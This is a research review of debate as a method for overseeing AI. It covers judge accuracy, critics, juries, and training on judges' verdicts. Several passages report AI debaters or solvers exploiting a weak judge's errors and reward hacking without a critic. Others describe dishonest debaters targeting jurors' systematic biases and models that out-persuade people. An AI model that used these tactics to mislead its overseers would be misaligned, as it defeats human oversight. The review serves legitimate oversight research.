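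Chen and colleagues tested two smaller models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Competitive debate was 88.4% accurate with a budget of four model calls but only 56.4% accurate with sixteen. Collaborative debate stayed between 90.0% and 90.6%. It avoided that drop but did not beat the better model alone, which scored 90.8% with sixteen calls.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple game. A competitive debater's payoff depends only on the verdict, with no penalty for any claim it makes. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which both debaters send messages that contain no information about the truth. A perfectly rational judge would ignore these messages and make errors as often as it would without a debate. A collaborative debater's payoff is the amount of information its message adds about the correct answer, so the judge's error rate can fall.

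This comparison favours cooperation from the start because Chen and colleagues evaluate competitive debate at its worst equilibrium and collaborative debate at its best. They also define the collaborative payoff as truth-seeking, but prompting a model to seek the truth doesn't guarantee that it will. They acknowledge that competitive debates can also reach an informative equilibrium, and they say this happened in earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues.

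### Lowering contentiousness during a debate

A protocol can begin competitively and become more cooperative. *SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024) does this with a number for contentiousness, meaning how confrontational the two models should be. The number starts at 0.9, and the system divides it by 1.2 before each round of rebuttals, giving 0.75, then about 0.63, and so on. The rebuttals stop when the number reaches 0.1, which allows at most 12 rounds, or earlier if the arguments stop improving. Both sides then write conciliatory closing remarks, and people review the arguments.

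The early rounds prompt each model to raise objections that it might leave out of a polite discussion, and the later rounds let it concede the other side's valid points. But the contentiousness setting can change a model's position as well as its tone. In Chang's examples about gene editing, GPT-4 opposed the technology at 0.9, weighed both sides at 0.5 and called for its active adoption at 0. Its position changed without any new evidence, so a conciliatory ending in SocraSynth can't show that the models have resolved their disagreement.

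Chang had separate models score the arguments from 1 to 10 for the strength of their reasons and the credibility of their sources. The models assessed "reasonableness" instead of truth because some of the intended questions, such as whether Elon Musk should have bought Twitter, have no definite answer. That is sensible for such questions, but it means a high score can't show whether lowering contentiousness makes answers more accurate.

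### Debate quality and correct answers

Other measures describe how a debate proceeded without checking its conclusion. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three models forecast how 20 events would affect inflation. Under one protocol, each model could read what the others had written earlier in the same round. Under another, it could read only the previous round. A third added a judge that ranked the models and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the next round. The models had no instructions to win or cooperate, so the experiment compares access to information and turn order, not competition and cooperation.

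Zargari Marandi measured how often models explicitly agreed or disagreed with one another, how much their vocabulary differed, and how far their forecasts converged. Forecasts converged most in the version with ranking and silencing, although removing one forecaster may itself have reduced the spread. Vocabulary differed most when the models couldn't read each other's answers. These measures don't show whether the forecasts were accurate, and differences in vocabulary don't necessarily mean the models had different ideas.

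Persuasiveness has the same limitation. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) staged 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters, with six turns in each debate. Five independent raters read each anonymized debate, named a winner and scored both sides on 11 aspects of quality.

The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It generally scored higher than the human debaters on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. A judge who gave more weight to presentation would therefore favour the model without finding its evidence stronger.

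Belluzzo and colleagues also recorded the raters' opinions before and after each debate. Raters tended to move towards the side they had named the winner, whether that was the model or a person. They may have named the side that persuaded them, or choosing a winner may have made that side's position more attractive. The study measures how well the debaters argued and how opinions changed, not how often raters reached a correct answer. To learn whether such shifts bring people closer to the truth, experimenters would need to repeat the test on questions with known answers and record the direction of each change.

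## When does a debate make its judge more accurate?

In experiments on questions with known answers, debate has raised judge accuracy most reliably when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When everyone saw the same material, model judges in 2024 experiments did little or no better after a debate than when they answered alone. In 2026 experiments on programming and logic problems, debate produced large gains for some pairs of models and none for others. The differences between those pairs are the best available evidence of what a judge needs from a debate.

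### Debates about a hidden text

Parrish and colleagues ran the first experiments in 2022. People argued for answers to hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts, taken from the QuALITY dataset, and other people judged. According to Kenton and colleagues, the arguments didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy, whether the debaters had one turn or two. Elasky and colleagues count this result among the evidence that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage.

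In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested debate with judges who could not see the story being debated. When the debaters were skilled humans, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no longer effective. Debate can therefore help when the text is hidden from the judge, but the debaters still have to find the right passages and use them well.

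In 2024, Khan and colleagues got much better results from model debaters, also using science-fiction stories hidden from the judge. Each question had two possible answers. To make the debaters more persuasive, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and a model choose the most convincing one.

| Accuracy (%) | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
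| Debate | 76 | 88 |
| With the story to read | 92.5 | about 89 |

For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the story. The comparable estimate for human judges, nearly all of the gap, is probably too high. It is based on 89% accuracy for people who read the story, a figure from an earlier QuALITY study. Khan and colleagues expect that figure to be too low for their own questions, because they kept only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly.

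For their human judges, Khan and colleagues also recruited 30 people, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best. They did not select for accuracy because that would have required an answer key. The judges gave 953 verdicts on a final set of 47 questions without learning whether they were right. Most of their extra errors in consultancy occurred when the consultant defended the wrong answer.

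The judges' confidence scores also helped indicate which verdicts were correct. When Khan and colleagues discarded every debate verdict given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were correct on 94% of those. A supervisor could use such a threshold to decide which questions need a closer look.

Khan and colleagues also tested the 2018 argument's assumption that telling the truth is easier than lying. They ran a tournament among 20 versions of four models and rated each one by how often it won. Debaters won more often when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters, so judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. These results support the assumption for debates about stories with a quotation tool, where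 the correct debater can prove what the text says.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these gains carried over to other kinds of question. They took 128 two-option questions from each of nine collections. In three collections, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge and debaters saw the same material. The ninth used images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

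The table compares debate with direct answering, without the article.

| Judge | Hidden article | Same material for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. With several judges and protocols to compare, a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence. Debate did beat consultancy on both kinds of question, but consultancy is a weak baseline.

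In the experiments with hidden articles, every judge, including the weakest, did best when it read the article itself. The debaters passed on only part of the useful information in the article, so these experiments mostly measure how well two opponents can convey a document to a judge who hasn't read it.

This explains much of the difference between the two columns. A judge who can't read the story starts near chance, so a single verified quotation is useful. A judge who sees the whole problem already has the evidence, so the debaters can add only reasoning. The judge has to assess that reasoning, half of which supports a wrong answer, with the same abilities that weren't enough to solve the problem.

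Kenton and colleagues suggest another cause is that developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates. They found that having judges reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference to their accuracy or lowered it, perhaps because weak judges then trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning.

### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues' May 2026 paper has the strongest results for model judges without a hidden text. They dropped the requirement that the two debaters disagree. One copy of a model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, reads it, reasons privately, then agrees or disagrees and explains why. A weaker model sees the problem and the whole solution and judges whether the solution is correct.

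The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a correct program must pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model must infer a rule and produce the exact grid. Some judges could solve few of the puzzles themselves. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of them alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it was judging, solved 62.5%.

In every format, the judge assessed the same solution, so any difference in its score came from what else it read:

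- **Answer only:** the problem and the solution.
- **Open consultancy:** the solution, followed by two speeches in which the proposer defends it.
- **First critique:** the solution and the critic's opening message.
- **Full debate:** the solution and the critique, followed by two rounds in which both debaters write at the same time.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues rewrote their online account, *When does debate help a weak judge*, and added competition mathematics. "Answer only" is the closest equivalent of direct answering here, because the judge labels a solution rather than producing one. The scores below are macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

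| Task and models (debaters / judge) | Answer only | Open consultancy | First critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic: Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
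| Maths: Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths: gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because full debate beat consultancy. One of the five is doubtful, because debate came out ahead only because consultancy lowered the judge's score. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 with the answer alone, 74.6 after a debate and 68.2 after consultancy.

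Compared with answer only, full debate raised the score by 15 to 19 points in three code and logic pairings and by about five points for the larger Qwen pair on mathematics. It lowered the score by five points for the smaller Qwen pair on mathematics and made almost no difference in the other three pairings.

In the three successful code and logic pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower after debate than after consultancy, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. If the verdicts served as rewards in training, accepting a wrong solution would teach the model to repeat the error, whereas rejecting a correct one would only withhold a reward. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct solutions when it saw the answer alone, and the first critique made it 33 points more likely to accept them.

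A commenter on the online account objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. The metric gives a higher score to judges whose verdicts are evenly balanced, even if random, and consultancy pushes judges towards accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating how random judges would score if they accepted the same share of solutions as the real ones. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the random judges scored 49.8 for debate and 48.7 for consultancy, so the effect accounts for about one of the 14 points between the two protocols. In ordinary judge accuracy, debate beat consultancy by 7.6 points for that pair and by about 11 for each of the logic pairings.

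The mathematics results are harder to interpret. Elasky and colleagues had left the subject out of their paper because the correctness of the final answer often didn't match the quality of the reasoning. In one pilot debate, the proposer reached the right number using a crucial step it hadn't justified, and the critic approved the step without checking it. If the debate were scored against an answer key, the critic's approval would count as a success.

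A faulty answer key can also make debate look worse than it is. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges accepted 90% of the programs marked wrong after a debate, against 30% when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to errors in the tasks, and an automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January there are ten such dates, but a program had to return nine to pass the test. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge's approval was counted as a mistake.

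### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helped in the pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and didn't help in the others. To test this, they scored the critic's decisions to agree or disagree in the same way as the judge's verdicts, then compared that score with the judge's score when the judge saw only the answer.

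In the three successful code and logic pairings, the critic clearly outscored the judge, and the judge's score after reading the critique came within three points of the critic's. In the gpt-oss code pairing, the critic scored slightly lower than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it scored only 0.7 points higher, so those two critics could do almost nothing to improve their judges' accuracy.

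A debate's effect on its judge's accuracy depends on whether the critic checks solutions better than the judge does. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at writing them. Every debater in the study met that condition, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but assessing 76% to 91% of solutions correctly.

The judge also has to test the critic's claims. An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge* describes a problem that asks for a tree (a branching structure) of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. A node's subtree is the node plus everything below it. The total is smallest when every other node is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has *n* nodes and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has one, so the total is 2*n* − 1.

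The proposer's program rejected only totals smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, found no error and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case where the program would fail. The judge derived the minimum for itself and tried three nodes with a total of three. No such tree exists, because the smallest possible total is five, but the program would not have rejected the request, so the judge changed its verdict.

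In another case, the gpt-oss critic was right but the judge still got it wrong. The program worked for every input from one upwards but wrongly printed 4 when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge included zero in a table of checks, but filled in that case by mistakenly assuming that the program had a special rule for it.

Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked something out for itself. In the three successful pairings, the judge did so in at least 78% of cases in every format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, because it had started summarizing the critic's opinion instead of checking the program.

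The June account weakens the case for this second condition. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge almost always wrote out its own checks, but its recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from judges accepting a better-informed critic's verdict.

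That limits what the experiment can show about oversight. The critic could agree whenever it thought the solution was right and had no reward for misleading anyone, so following it was a good policy. A judge that followed a deceptive critic in the same way would accept its false claims. The judge and critic also came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may have shared blind spots.

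Another test supports the first condition. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge on code with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The judge's score after consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while its score after debate stayed at about 83. The advantage of debate shrank from 14 points to about three because the stronger judge no longer needed the debaters' help.

Part of the original 14-point benefit came from the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and create its own test. With a simpler prompt, the smaller judge scored 77.4 after consultancy and 84.7 after debate, so a safer estimate of debate's benefit is about seven points. With both the simpler prompt and the larger judge, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, did worse with the simpler prompt in every format, partly because more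 of its verdicts were unreadable.

Together with the results from 2024, this suggests that debate helps judges in a middle range of ability. A judge as capable as the debaters gains little because it can check the answer alone. A very weak judge, such as Gemma 7B or Qwen3-4B, may be unable to use a good argument. Five pairings are too few to show where that range begins and ends, and they differed in general ability as well as in the gap between critic and judge. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the gap on a small set of problems with known answers before relying on debate for a new kind of task.

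### One critique or a full debate

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful code and logic pairings, the judge reached the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. The remaining speeches used more computation without making the judge measurably more accurate. The smaller Qwen pair's mathematics score was five points lower after a full debate than after a single critique.

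The gain doesn't seem to come merely from giving the judge more to read. Elasky and colleagues tried double consultancy on the code problems. Compared with a single consultant, it made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by nearly six points. Unlike a critic, a second consultant doesn't examine the first one's work.

These results agree with earlier findings that additional rounds rarely help a model judge. They also support using a shorter protocol, in which one model answers, another checks the answer once, and the judge decides. But this experiment gave the critic no reason to mislead the judge, so the proposer had little to correct. Rebuttals would matter more if the critic's first message were false or misleading.

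Training experiments give some support to that view. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compared an ordinary judge with a weakened one that could not reason privately and had fewer than 50 words for its reply. A rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge, but it kept the weakened judge's verdicts reliable for longer during training. The weakened judge was unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it depended more on what the debaters wrote.

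### Training on the judge's verdicts

Better verdicts at test time don't guarantee better models after training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tests this directly on two-option questions from QuALITY, the kind of question where debate already worked best. Judge accuracy rose by a modest four percentage points after the debaters had trained to win, and the training didn't require an answer key. Training a consultant to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

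*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested debate on competition-style mathematics, with no information hidden from the judge. A team at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and kept the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite unchanged as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic and could write up to 50, 100 or 150 words of critique before the verdict, depending on the run.

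The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The model learned from both roles at once. The team kept the answer key out of this training and used it only to measure the results.

The main measure was the solver's accuracy on new problems, not the judge's. It peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. It reached 77.3% in a separate run where rewards came from the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on a weak judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, and the team acknowledges that its statistics overstate the certainty of the gain because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

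The difference after the peak matters more, because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and need a method that still works if they train for too long. Without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising while the solver's accuracy at mathematics fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held close to its peak.

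The critic had to learn alongside the solver, because debate did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs with a fixed critic. The team also trained a critic separately, using the answer key. This critic learned to label solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right label. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic can identify the answer and still fail to get the judge to use it.

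In another test, the team told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as before, apparently because it was easier to win by solving the problem. The team calls this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct. The judge could also check a mathematical solution step by step, which it couldn't do for a research plan or a disputed value judgment.

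Wells and colleagues ran a similar mathematics experiment in 2026, which the DeepMind team describes alongside its own. Their starting model had nearly mastered the problems, so they limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) to leave it room to improve. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the judge's verdicts became less reliable, because debaters trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to exploit its errors.

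## Do people and models judge debates equally well?

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared people and language models as judges of the same debates. People became more accurate, while the change in the models' accuracy ranged from a clear gain to a clear loss. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, overstates the contrast, because the people and the models started at very different levels of accuracy.

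### Separating belief from debate

The debates covered ten developments that few people know much about, such as nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Before giving a first verdict, each person said which of two general statements was true, for instance that someone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one had.

This general belief tends to carry over to the narrower statements the debaters defend. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will doubt that the United States restricted a market for them. In the human experiments, people's answers about the general belief and the narrower statement matched 67% of the time. Carro and colleagues kept the numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs roughly equal, randomly removing responses from the larger group when necessary. This let them count both the wrong answers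 a debate corrected and the right answers it made wrong.

The 507 participants were non-experts recruited online, and each took part in one of five conditions. One group questioned a single consultant for three rounds, and the other four read a debate. Of those four, one answered again about the same statements and another answered about a related question. The last two answered about the same statements and then discussed the debate, one with other people and one with two models.

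### How people changed their answers

| | People | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Wrong to right (%) | Right to wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 20.7 | 4.3 |
| Debate, correct general belief | 47 | 61.7 | 70.2 | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| Debate, mistaken general belief | 45 | 20.0 | 44.4 | 28.9 | 4.4 |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

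Debate moved many more people towards the right answer than away from it. Consultancy moved about as many in each direction, as expected when the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving accuracy.

The overall gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028) after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, but the separate gains for the two belief groups were not. People with a mistaken belief remained below chance after the debate.

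The final score of 57.6% is modest. It means 53 of 92 people were right, and coin-tossing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The starting score of 41.3% was unusually low, so some of the 16-point gain may be luck.

The two discussion groups help to check this, because they gave a second answer after the debate and before any discussion. Adding them to the 92 people above makes 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Fifty-eight switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. This gain of about ten points is smaller than the headline figure but better supported, and the final score is clearly above chance.

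Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. In that condition, accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one, but 58.4% was not significantly above chance.

### How model judges changed theirs

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to five commercial models without assigning them any belief. After debate, only GPT-5.2's accuracy changed significantly, and it rose. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by six points after debate, which was not quite significant (p = 0.068), and by a significant eight points after consultancy.

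The last two columns of the table use the study's counts of changed answers. They show the share of initially wrong answers that judges corrected, and the share of initially right answers that they gave up.

| Judge | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Right answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (all 324) | 48.5 | 58.6 | 35 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 43 | 1 |
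| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 43 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 63 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 30 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 18 | 10 |

All five models abandoned a smaller share of their right answers than people did, and three corrected a larger share of their wrong ones. People's accuracy rose more because about half of their answers were wrong to begin with. If people had started at 85% accuracy and changed their answers at the same rates, their accuracy would have fallen to about 77%, lower than Claude Sonnet 4's.

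This comparison is rough because each model had only 14 to 30 wrong answers to correct, and the questions that a well-informed judge gets wrong may be harder than the rest. But it does mean the averages can't show that people judge debates better than models do. Carro and colleagues note that the models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so a debate could add little.

Three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, did worse. They started at 68% to 74% and ended at 48% to 63%, although only Gemma's fall was significant. Most of the loss came from debates where the correct argument appeared second.

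Ability alone doesn't explain these results. The small models may have lost accuracy because they are much weaker than the debaters, but people gained accuracy although they presumably know even less about these topics than the small models do.

### Beliefs assigned by prompt

Carro and colleagues wrote a belief into each model's instructions so that the models would start with mistaken beliefs, as half the people did. Each model judged every debate twice, once with the correct general belief and once with the mistaken one.

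| Accuracy (%), before → after | Correct belief | Mistaken belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 52.3 → 50.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 | 51.5 → 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 | 52.5 → 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 53.8 → 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 | 50.3 → 60.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92.0 → 75.0 | 11.0 → 21.0 | 51.5 → 48.0 |

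GPT-5.2's average accuracy barely changed because two large shifts nearly cancelled out. With the correct belief it became almost perfect, and with the mistaken belief it lost most of the few right answers it had. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the same pattern, though its shifts in this test were small enough to be chance. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude, moving its accuracy towards 50% with either belief. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with either belief, and their average gains were significant.

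As a judge, GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its wrong answers when it had no assigned belief, but only about 4% when told to hold a mistaken one. The prompt told the judge to respond authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. The debates were the same in both conditions, so the difference may largely reflect how the model followed instructions, which people with mistaken beliefs of their own don't have, rather than debate hardening its views.

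The experiment also used only one set of topics, and no outside expert checked its statements. For example, one general statement scored as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A well-informed judge might reject this, because its truth depends on what counts as an organ.

### Beliefs that people already hold

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people have stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about it and 34 with skeptical views. Each person judged several claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and it could cite sources. The judges could ask questions.

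Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for skeptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% and raised the skeptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. Rahman and colleagues say the mainstream group benefited most, because its final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for skeptics. That contrast comes from consultancy's opposite effects on the two groups.

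When judges started with the right answer and a single adviser, the consultant, argued for the wrong one, only 49% kept the right answer. Judges' stated confidence was also less reliable after consultancy than after debate. On the Brier score, a squared-error measure of confidence where lower is better, judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25.

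These results support the finding that debate helps people, but they are a weaker test of how it affects people with mistaken beliefs. Skeptics started at 62.0% and the mainstream group at 64.2%, so a person's general outlook had little effect on their initial judgments of these claims. In Carro and colleagues' study, by contrast, people with a mistaken general belief started at 20%.

The two studies also had different results for models. Rahman and colleagues' model judge scored 69.8% after debate, about the same as people. When they gave it personas based on people's backgrounds and beliefs, it scored 78.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that assigned beliefs may have overridden the models' knowledge more strongly in their own study.

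*Confirmation bias* (2026), presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, reanalyzed earlier oversight experiments and found that human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve. Recording judges' answers before the debate doesn't remove it, because background knowledge can still help them assess the arguments. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, for example, one debater mentioned Concorde, which would be more convincing to a judge who had heard of it.

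### Votes and juries

Using several judges can reduce errors if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges vote, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is:

*p*²(3 − 2*p*)

If each judge is right 59% of the time, the majority is right about 63% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Voting therefore magnifies the judges' initial advantage or disadvantage, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

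Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes after the experiment. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain after the debate was significant with both methods. The methods differed by only two groups after the debate, which is weak evidence for weighting votes by confidence. The 62.5% for simple voting is close to the 63% that the formula predicts.

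Confidence was more useful for deciding which human verdicts to trust. Among people who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100 after the debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% overall in that analysis.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, although they became more confident. When people discussed the debate with two models, one arguing for each statement, their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the change was not significant.

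Carro and colleagues used prompts to assign beliefs in the model panels, so that the majority held the correct belief in half the panels and the mistaken one in the other half. The table shows the main results. Accuracy refers to the panel's decision in the rows for voting and forced consensus, and to each judge's own answer in the other rows.

| Panel | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | After discussion (%) |
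|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 | – |
| 3 copies, confidence-weighted vote | 52.5 | 55.3 | – |
| 3 copies, discussion | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| 3 copies, forced consensus | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| 7 copies, discussion | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| 3 mixed judges, discussion | 59.8 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| 7 mixed judges, discussion | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

Neither form of voting produced a significant gain. Weighting votes by confidence was unlikely to help much, because the models' confidence depended more on their assigned beliefs than on whether their answers were correct. Judges assigned a mistaken belief were less confident when they gave the right answer.

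Forcing judges to reach a consensus significantly lowered accuracy, by five points. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because about 4% of panels never agreed and Carro and colleagues counted all of these as wrong.

When three copies of the same model held a discussion without having to reach consensus, minority judges who started with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest from this that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones. But the difference was not significant, and it was reversed in the mixed panels.

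Only the seven mixed judges improved significantly through discussion, by six points. They came from five models and had different demographic personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. The study did not test voting with mixed panels.

*SLMJury* (2026) explains why panels of models may gain so little. It considers *K* judges with the same error rate ε and an average correlation ρ between their errors. The variance of the panel's error is:

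ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

Seven judges reduce the variance of a single judge by about 86% if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but by only about 17% if ρ is 0.8. When *SLMJury* combined its five best judges into every possible panel of three, the best panel scored 89.61%, just 0.06 points above the best single judge, because the judges shared most of their mistakes. Panels that discussed yes-or-no verdicts also failed to beat their strongest member, since a confident but wrong judge could persuade one that had been right.

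The theoretical case for juries therefore depends on diversity. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a diverse jury might make this harder. Voudouris and colleagues also predicted that a majority vote would preserve any bias the jurors share, as happened in the panels of identical models. But Carro and colleagues' debaters defended fixed statements, while Voudouris and colleagues are concerned with a harder case, in which a debater can search for claims that a particular jury gets wrong.

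*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes changing the debate protocol rather than the judges. The protocol assumes that a human judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, tries to prove a statement, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also change some of the judge's answers, so Alice's argument has to hold even if a few answers are wrong, whichever they are. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone would choose ε. People in Carro and colleagues' study were still wrong about 41% of the time after reading a debate, so such a protocol would have to break questions into parts that people rarely get wrong.

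### When the persuader is better than any person

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to measure how easily current models can change people's minds. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

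Models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. After 43 of the debaters practised with a tool that showed what the model would have said in their place, they still trailed by 4.1 points. In another experiment, relative to a neutral conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised about three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

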